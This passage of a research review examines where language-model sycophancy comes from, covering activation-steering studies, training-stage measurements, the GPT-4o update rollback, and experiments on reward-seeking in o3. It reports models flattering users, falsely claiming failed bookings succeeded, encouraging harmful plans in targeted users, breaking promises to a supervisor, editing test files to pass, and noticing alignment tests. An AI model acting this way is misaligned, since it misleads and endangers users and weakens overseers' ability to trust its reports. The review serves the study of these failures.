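Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this method, producing a "persona vector" from a description of a trait. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues' vectors for sycophancy, evil and a tendency to hallucinate caused the corresponding behaviour, and that both prompts and training data could shift a model along these vectors, strengthening or weakening the traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) add in *The Assistant Axis* that the vectors can detect changes in character after fine-tuning, and that Chen and colleagues proposed steering during training to prevent unwanted changes.

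Sycophancy may not be a single trait. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested models on sums and simple facts they got right when asked neutrally. In the early layers, the activation direction for agreeing with a user's false claim was almost identical to the one for agreeing with a true claim, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity was about 0.07, which means the two were nearly unrelated, though they partly converged again later. Praise for the user had a separate direction throughout. Steering along one direction had little effect on the other behaviours, so a developer could stop a model from accepting that 18 − 12 = 5 without stopping it from praising users. This complicates the idea of one sycophantic character, although people can also flatter without agreeing.

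Other attempts have been less successful. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction for reducing sycophancy also reduced agreement with true statements. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction usable for studying why models give in to pushback.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for a link with character in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They steered models towards general roles, using vectors that didn't come from data about sycophancy. On average, the vectors for Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. But vectors for conformist roles such as Peacekeeper didn't reliably increase sycophancy. Random vectors also reduced it in Qwen, so part of the effect there may come from disturbing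 the network in any direction.

Even a perfect sycophancy vector would not establish why a model flatters users. It would show that the network represents sycophancy and that the trait affects its answers, but a model that flattered users to earn reward could have such a vector too.

### A flaw in the character, or a lapse from it

On this account, the assistant attends to users because helpful people attend to those they help. Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles and calculated the direction from those roles to the default assistant. When they steered two pretrained networks along this "Assistant Axis", the networks wrote more text from the point of view of consultants and therapists, and more often described themselves with words like friendly, kind and helpful. The assistant therefore seems to inherit much of its personality from agreeable human characters in the pretraining text.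 Such a character would naturally tend to flatter, and raters who prefer agreement would strengthen that tendency.

Some of the most harmful flattery, however, came from models that had moved away from the Assistant. In one simulated conversation, a user came to believe that they were uncovering a new kind of mind in Qwen 3 32B. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, the model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." Its activations had drifted far along the axis, as they tended to do when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed a model about its own nature. Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with a correction to the activations:

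$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis and $\tau$ is a typical position along it. If the model's position, $\langle h, v\rangle$, is below $\tau$, the correction moves it up to $\tau$; otherwise nothing changes. With the correction, the model hedged and stopped encouraging the delusion. On prompts designed to bring out harmful personas, the correction cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of ability.

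Everyday sycophancy, by contrast, seems to belong to a model's default character, so holding the model more firmly to that character wouldn't remove it. In Kelkar and colleagues' test, with no emotional conversation beforehand, the unsteered Gemma matched the user's philosophical opinion 60% of the time and the unsteered Qwen 84%. Guessing would have matched it half the time.

Magee, Arora and Munn (2022), in *Structured Like a Language Model*, describe a similar loss of commitment in psychoanalytic terms. They interviewed chatbots built on InstructGPT and compared its training to a superego that represses what the network absorbed from the internet. One bot, Ali, first said no scenario would justify deception, then agreed under further questioning that it could be ethical to make a chatbot lie. Magee and colleagues interpret this as transference, in which the model's commitments pass from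 its training to the person it is talking to. They place their method close to "fictocriticism" and acknowledge that the conversations are hard to reproduce and some questions were leading. The interviews give no evidence of what happens inside the network, and without matching interviews with the untuned GPT-3, they can't show that human feedback made the bots yield. A tendency to keep a conversation consistent could produce the same replies.

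### What the view predicts

| Situation | Separate habits | A character | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request unlike anything in training | Response depends on which trained cases it resembles | The model acts as that sort of person would | The model guesses what its grader would like |
| The model learns that its grader now penalises agreement | No change without retraining | Little change, unless the news reads as a request | Agreement falls at once |
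| Developers retrain it with a stricter grader on medical questions only | Change mostly on medical questions | Change on other subjects too | Change wherever it expects the stricter grader |

The second row is harder to test than it looks, because a helpful character might take information about the grader as a hint about what its developers or users want, and change its answers for their sake.

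The character version also predicts side effects that the other two columns do not. Marks and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant for answering "I don't know" when it does know will make it more willing to lie in general. By the same reasoning, raters who reward praise for work that the model can recognise as poor may be teaching it dishonesty as well as flattery. Rewarding candour on a few subjects should also make an assistant more candid on others.

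## Does the pull towards users come from pretraining, paid raters or users' own ratings?

All three contribute, but to different kinds of sycophancy. Pretrained models already lean towards a user's stated opinion or claim. The habit of giving up a correct answer when the user objects mostly appears after pretraining, often before any training on preferences. Training on paid raters' choices then increases some forms of sycophancy and reduces others. Training on users' own ratings has produced the most striking flattery, although the evidence is one incident with several possible causes, one company's experiment and some simulations.

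### Early disagreement over pretrained models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested whether models side with users who state a view. In one prompt, a natural language processing researcher says she disagrees with the claim that most recent work on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the assistant agrees with the claim. Larger models sided with the user much more often. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and models showed the tendency even before any RLHF. If these results were right, raters' approval couldn't be the main cause.

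The blogger nostalgebraist found this result startling, since a pretrained network has no obvious reason to predict that a character called "Assistant" shares Alice's opinion. Nostalgebraist's *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023) reports results from one of the tests on OpenAI's models. The pretrained models davinci and davinci-002 sided with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, where 50% means no lean, and size made no difference. Two models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, leaned towards the user. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that the pretrained GPT-4 scored 56.7%.

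Readers looked for a difference in method to explain the conflict. Perez suggested that nostalgebraist had averaged probabilities, whereas the Anthropic team had counted the prompts on which the user's answer was more likely, but counting gave much the same result. Ending the prompt with "I believe the best answer is" changed the two scores only to 56.7% and 52.6%. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic's zero-step model had already learned to imitate polite, helpful conversations, though the paper's wording suggests that it hadn't. The most plausible suggestion was that how much a model sides with users depends on its pretraining text, because people mostly agree with one another on some websites and mostly argue on others.

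Google's models behaved more like Anthropic's. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study of PaLM in which pretrained models with at least 62 billion parameters were sycophantic. Larger models were more sycophantic, and instruction tuning increased the effect.

### Open models at each stage of training

Some developers now publish their models from every stage of training, along with most of the training data, so outsiders can see when sycophancy appears. Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under increasingly forceful rebuttals. Another used the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues. The last measured how often a model giving personal advice validated the user's feelings, avoided direct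 guidance or accepted a questionable premise.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
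| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

All three pretrained models sided with the user on opinions more than 70% of the time, so the newer evidence supports Perez and colleagues on this point. Scores for opinions and advice rose sharply between pretraining and preference training. OLMo 3's biggest rise on opinions, nearly 12 points, came after preference training, when its developers trained it on answers that a program can check. A model can therefore become more agreeable in a stage where nobody rates its answers.

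The pretrained models' scores are the least certain, because those models often produced malformed text. Yang and colleagues filtered out incoherent answers, but a pretrained model only continues text and doesn't give advice the way an assistant does. Some of the jump on the advice test may therefore come from learning to write like an assistant.

Yang and colleagues also calculated a direction in each model for agreeing with users' opinions, then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated that direction. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In each family, the four highest-scoring datasets all came from fine-tuning. Datasets about personas tended to score highly, and the highest-scoring ones were full of words such as "pleased" and "glad". They conclude that fine-tuning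 exposes models to more sycophancy than preference training does.

However, exposure to sycophantic text is a poor guide to its influence, because preference training works on the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, OLMo 3's sycophancy almost disappeared, even though the model saw exactly the same text.

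Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of AI models. The more sycophantic the writer of the preferred answers was relative to the writer of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model became. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy accounted for 76% of the variation among the trained models. Training models to imitate only the preferred answers had less than half the effect of DPO, which also uses the rejected ones. Tülu 3's original preference training made it slightly less sycophantic. But when the researchers rewrote its preference data so that a very sycophantic model wrote the preferred answers and a much less sycophantic one wrote the rejected answers, its sycophancy more than doubled. Preference training can therefore greatly increase sycophancy or slightly reduce it, and in this experiment human raters did not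 cause the difference.

### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". The other is giving up an earlier answer when the user objects. The team tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions.

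Counting changed answers can mislead, because a model that is surer of its answer needs a stronger push to change it. Yao and colleagues therefore define the push of a claim as

$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})} - \log\frac{p(\text{own answer} \mid \text{claim})}{p(\text{suggested answer} \mid \text{claim})}$$

Suppose a pretrained model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a particular wrong answer 20%, while its tuned version gives them 95% and 1%. The odds in favour of the right answer are 3 to 1 in the pretrained model and 95 to 1 in the tuned one. If a user suggests the wrong answer and this divides those odds by ten in both models, the push is $\log 10$, or about 2.3, in each. The pretrained model switches to the wrong answer, since its odds are now 3 to 10, but the tuned model doesn't, since its odds are still 95 to 10. Counting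 switches would make the tuned model look much less sycophantic, though the suggestion pushed both equally.

By this measure, deference begins in pretraining. Pretrained models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Across ten such comparisons in all the model families and question sets, the difference went in the same direction for pretrained models and their released versions 196 times out of 200. But writing "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so much of that effect wasn't deference to anybody.

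Models give in to objections mostly because of training after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models usually kept their answers. Released models gave up more than half of the answers they were least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most sure of. When the user named a wrong alternative, OLMo 2 changed every one of the answers it was most sure of. A model that treated the user's view as evidence would have given in less often when it was surer of its answer, as Qwen2.5 did.

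In Tülu 3, this habit was strongest right after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. Raters' choices between answers therefore can't have created the habit in that model, except indirectly, through fine-tuning examples written by preference-trained models. In OLMo 2, the habit grew at every stage.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the pull to later training. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion and a false earlier answer from the assistant. The pretrained Llama 3.1 switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one 11 times, while its tuned version did so about 5,950 times. The pattern was similar in three other model families. This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, who found that pretrained models switch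 more often than tuned ones when a user's claim comes before the question.

The figures are counts, though, and include only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. A pretrained model that struggled with prompts written for a chat assistant would have had fewer chances to switch its answer. Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of each cue in the pretrained models' activations. The signs were clearest for a user's suggestion, which fits the idea that deference to claims starts early in training.

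Qwen2.5 was the exception in their results. Its pretrained version switched about 5,580 times, compared with 3,680 for the tuned version. Its developers had used tuned Qwen2 models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which may explain the difference. If so, a model could pick up raters' preferences during pretraining, from text that earlier assistants wrote or selected. Newer pretrained models may therefore be more sycophantic than those of 2022 partly because of the preference training of earlier models.

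Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found that OLMo 3 forms directions for traits such as sycophancy within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and that these early directions could still steer the finished assistant. We would expect a network to learn to represent sycophancy early because it has to predict what flatterers write, but this doesn't mean that it flatters anyone by default.

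### What paid raters add

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants that had learned from human feedback: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They used four tasks:

- **Feedback on writing:** Users asked for comments on arguments, poems and maths solutions. The assistants were more positive when users said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when users said they disliked it.
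- **Challenges:** Users questioned correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and the assistants sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one even after calling themselves highly confident.
- **Suggested answers:** Users tentatively proposed a wrong answer. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the least.
- **Repeated mistakes:** Users attributed famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

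These results showed that sycophancy was widespread, but not that raters caused it, because the comparison included no untuned models. Better evidence comes from the preference data, where matching the user's beliefs helped predict which answer raters chose, and from an experiment in which Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against Claude 2's reward model.

Sycophancy fell when best-of-N selection chose among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common, even though the same reward model had made repeated mistakes rarer under best-of-N selection. The two tests started from different models, and reinforcement learning also used a broad mix of prompts, so habits learned on some could have spread to others.

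A fall in sycophancy doesn't show that the reward model was unbiased. Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Selecting answers with this version consistently gave less sycophantic results than selecting with the original. They also had a model told to be sycophantic generate 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. The highest-scoring answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% if a perfect judge of truth had chosen.

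Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that earlier stages contributed. But they point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out. Raters can therefore be partly responsible for sycophancy that began before reinforcement learning.

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap directly. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often with challenges than with tentative suggestions. The proportion was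 similar across question sets and reward model designs.

In their best-of-N test, sycophancy moved in the direction of the gap, even though they measured the gap on one model's answers and selected from another model's. A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic overall than the version before reinforcement learning.

This is the clearest evidence that a reward model can push an assistant towards users, but it has limits. The researchers instructed a model to agree with users or correct them, so its answers may differ from those it would normally write. A positive gap on a minority of prompts also doesn't show that sycophancy will rise overall, because that depends on how undecided the model is on each prompt and how large the gaps are. The experiment began with finished reward models, so it can't show how much of their preference for agreement came from paid raters.

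### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involving users' own ratings is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI considered the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

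Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those for behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each new model thought it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone. They hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process included no test for it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the staff's impressions and released the model.

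OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May OpenAI wrote that launching the update had been "the wrong call".

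OpenAI's "early assessment" was that changes which had each looked beneficial may together have caused the sycophancy. It believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

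A new signal can have this effect without anyone changing the old one. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.6 points above an agreeing answer, and users' clicks score the agreeing answer 1 point above the correction. With only the primary signal, the correction wins by 0.6. If the developer gives the primary signal 60% of the weight and clicks 40%, the agreeing answer wins by 0.4 − 0.36 = 0.04 points. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't publish its weights.)

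The episode shows that user ratings can fail to reveal a problem, since the A/B test came out well. It's weaker evidence that training on such ratings caused the problem, because several things changed at once and OpenAI didn't report the obvious test, which was to retrain the model without the thumbs signal. Its account also suggests that the older reward had been limiting sycophancy rather than driving it.

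### Training on hearts

Meta ran a more controlled experiment with its own chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user would put a heart emoji on an answer. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, often in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing, and often when saying goodbye. The researchers chose this signal because it was common enough to learn from and correlated with continued use. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

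They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.1 weight increased hearts by 9.7% and the 0.3 weight by 28%. From a baseline of one heart per thousand messages, a 28% increase adds fewer than three hearts per 10,000 messages. Yet the researchers saw the model's general manner become more positive and "bubbly". Rare reactions from a small share of users can therefore change how an assistant talks to everyone.

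The reward for hearts conflicted with the other rewards. Helpfulness scores fell further as its weight increased, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions. The heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely gave them hearts. When the researchers optimised for hearts too strongly, the assistant began ending its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

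This experiment isolates the effect of user feedback much better than OpenAI's episode does, since only one weight differed between versions. But warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, since an assistant can be warm while correcting a mistake. The experiment shows that users' reactions can make an assistant more eager to please, but not whether they also make it less willing to disagree.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

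In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what could happen if some users reward harmful answers. They used other language models to play the users, which avoided exposing real people to the results. The assistant, Llama 3 8B, had already had safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, received the equivalent of a thumbs up or down, and learned from the best- and worst-rated conversations.

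When every simulated user rewarded answers that pleased them, the assistant learned within a few rounds to agree with extreme political views and encourage people who wanted to return to drug use. It also sometimes told users that their flights were booked when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and rated the good news highly.

The researchers then made only some users of the therapy chatbot exploitable. Even when these were just 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. If 98 users in 100 approve only of good advice and 2 approve only of encouragement, the assistant gets 98 approvals by giving everyone good advice, 2 by encouraging everyone, and 100 by telling the two groups apart. Tests that average over many users can easily miss this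 behaviour, and the assistant's scores on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues were no different from before training.

These experiments show what a model can learn from a given kind of feedback, but not how common that feedback is. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users aren't realistic in every setting. In one setting, users who took harmful advice always had a good experience and rated the assistant more highly afterwards. But because 2% of users was enough, the argument holds even if only a few real users rate this way.

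### Whether people should rate answers to their own prompts

Users who click a thumb or a heart are rating answers to their own messages, while paid raters often rate answers to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. People whose prompts contain a misconception usually believe it, while an independent rater may not.

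How much this matters should depend on how common the belief is. Suppose raters who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and raters who don't hold it choose it 40% of the time. The last column below shows how often a model agrees after training at β = 2, if it agreed 30% of the time at first and all answers of the same kind get the same score. (The numbers are again invented.)

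| Who rates the answers | Choose the agreeing answer | Model agrees after training |
|---|---|---|
| The person who wrote the prompt | 80% | 87% |
| Independent raters, 75% of whom hold the belief | 70% | 70% |
| Independent raters, 25% of whom hold the belief | 50% | 30% |
| Independent raters, 5% of whom hold the belief | 42% | 18% |

Independent raters would help a great deal with beliefs that few others share, such as a user's confidence in their own business plan, but would hardly help with a myth that most people believe.

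Williams and colleagues describe another reason why sycophancy might get worse when people rate replies to their own prompts. An assistant normally knows nothing about a paid rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common. But a user's message contains clues about the person who will rate the reply, and the assistant can learn to use those clues to adapt its reply. It can do the same with paid raters who hold the conversation themselves, as they did for Anthropic's early helpfulness data.

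This complicates the evidence on paid raters, because Sharma and colleagues used the same dataset to show that matching the user's beliefs makes an answer more likely to be preferred. The users themselves chose between the answers, so the result may not carry over to raters who judge answers to other people's prompts. In the same researchers' test of misconceptions, independent raters still preferred some sycophantic answers, so having someone other than the user rate the answers doesn't remove the bias. The test doesn't show whether it reduces the bias, because the people who wrote the prompts didn't rate the same answers.

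The GPT-4o episode and Meta's experiment fit the conjecture but can't confirm it either, because users' clicks differ from paid comparisons in too many other ways. Users rate one answer at a time, only when they feel like it, and without instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the lead of agreeable answers differed greatly between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Their comparison has a similar weakness, since the two datasets have different raters, prompts and answers.

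A direct test would recruit people who hold a particular misconception and randomly assign half to write a question based on it and half to rate answers to other people's questions. A second group, who don't hold the misconception, would also either write such a question on request or rate answers to other people's questions. Everyone would choose between answers that agree with the misconception and answers that correct it, matched for length and tone.

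| | Wrote the prompt | Didn't write the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the misconception | Tests the usual situation of a user rating a chatbot | Shows the effect of sharing the belief alone |
| Doesn't hold it | Shows the effect of authorship alone | Tests the usual situation of a knowledgeable paid rater |

If raters who believe a prompt's false claim favour the agreeing answer equally whether or not they wrote the prompt, then shared beliefs explain the bias, and developers should look for better-informed raters. If people who wrote the prompt favour that answer even when they know it's wrong, they may simply like answers that agree with what they wrote. The conjecture would be doubtful if raters who believed the claim and wrote the prompt were no more biased than well-informed raters who didn't write it.

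The researchers would then need to train a separate reward model and assistant for each group of raters, using the same number of choices and the same base policy, and test the assistants on misconceptions that none of the raters had seen. Comparing the raters' choices wouldn't be enough, because OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after training on comparisons that mostly favoured correction. Some of the assistants should also see background details about the person who will rate them, and others should not. If the extra sycophancy appears only when those details are visible, the assistant is adapting to individual raters, and hiding the details during training would be a cheaper remedy than finding new raters.

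## Do trained models act on what they believe is rewarded?

Some models do, at least on coding tasks and in tests of honesty. Researchers took two copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from late in its reinforcement learning and gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. One copy broke an explicit promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. But o3's reinforcement learning aimed to make it more capable, and an attempt to reproduce the effect in an open model failed. Nobody has yet reported the same experiment on a chat assistant before and after training on human approval.

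### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model that acts to help users and a model that acts to score well behave identically whenever the grader rewards help. Saying in the prompt that the grader rewards something else doesn't reliably distinguish them, because capable models recognise the trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose answer looked loyal to users, but which had reasoned that it should side with them because graders would reward that.

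They therefore changed what models believed by training them on invented documents:

1. They described an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader gives higher marks for list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python), while users prefer ordinary loops.
2. A language model expanded the description of each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
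3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

The documents describe what each party wants and never how an AI model behaves, since a copy could otherwise just imitate the behaviour it had read about. The result is a grader gap:

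$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want the opposite}) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite},\ \text{users want } f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy's code has the feature $f$. If the copies used comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero.

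An earlier version of the experiment failed because it changed only one party's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, if a chat assistant learned that raters like bullet points and then used more of them, it might have inferred that users like them too. Giving the other party the opposite preference prevents that inference.

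### The gap across o3's training

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from one training run of o3. They used three choices of coding style with no right answer, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to any authority it had read about. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that involved a moral dilemma. The team also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or remembered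 more of them because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explained the results.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task.

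| Checkpoint | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues use log-odds for coding style because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move many percentage points. On the promise test, the belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 later.

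The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Its honesty did depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. Learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little, but learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its word most of the time, even though it also believed that its developers wanted the task finished.

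In one transcript, which the team picked as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail if it kept its promise, so it made the promise and broke it. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in another test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

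### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

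On the other three sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average. The researchers suggest that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. OpenAI had also taught the original to rank company policy above users' requests. The extra training did move it towards users. The explanation is plausible, but it means that a model moderately inclined to please users could look like one that follows its grader, which limits what the results can show about sycophancy.

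A further check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, which both had learned to pass by editing the test files. This training increased the average gap on list comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had picked up reward-seeking more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, and a model that had learned only to edit them would have no reason to change how it builds lists. Training on one kind of cheating therefore seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more attentive to its grader in general.

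### Siding with the grader against the user

In the altered gpt-oss-120b, the gap between the grader and users alone grew from 29 to 83 points. These copies had learned what users prefer but mostly wrote what the grader preferred.

Højmark and colleagues give a simpler example from a late o3 checkpoint. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray data from a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the conflict and answered 4, which met the grader's apparent criterion but not the user's request.

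In most conversations, raters and users want roughly the same thing, so a reward-seeking assistant can seem devoted to the user. But it would flatter users only as far as it expected flattery to score well, and it would favor the raters' preferences when the two differ. If raters reward confident answers and a patient wants to know how uncertain a diagnosis is, the assistant would sound confident.

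We can't infer from the o3 results how often chat assistants behave like this, because the results come from a single capability run, before any safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model can do in one setting and not in another. They suggest that a model might rely on simple habits for satisfying users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders on tasks that resemble those in its reinforcement learning.

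### A failed replication

The effect may also be specific to certain training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate it on the open model OLMo 3, tested before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers.

This could mean that OLMo 3's training didn't produce reward-seeking, or that the documents didn't change the model's beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, so they warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous.

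Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by nearly 12 points in this same stage of training. If the null result is right, a model could become considerably more agreeable without attending more to its grader, as we would expect if training had strengthened a habit or a character.

### What models write about their graders

Models' written reasoning provides broader but less reliable evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI studied how often models reason about grading or oversight outside the task's story. They call this metagaming. During o3's capability training, metagaming increased on tests of both ability and alignment. The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment training.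 Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because metagaming also rose on a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

Later training had uneven effects. Between the end of the capability run and the released o3, metagaming fell only from 62% to 58% on an impossible coding task. On the test about falsified reports, it fell from 55% to 3%, and misaligned actions fell from 95% to less than 1%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing its reasons down.

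They also examined a sample of ChatGPT traffic and confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns, or 3 in 10,000. Explicit thoughts about a grader are evidently rare in ordinary chat, which is some evidence against the idea that assistants constantly calculate what a rater would like. The evidence is not very strong, since a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations, which found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

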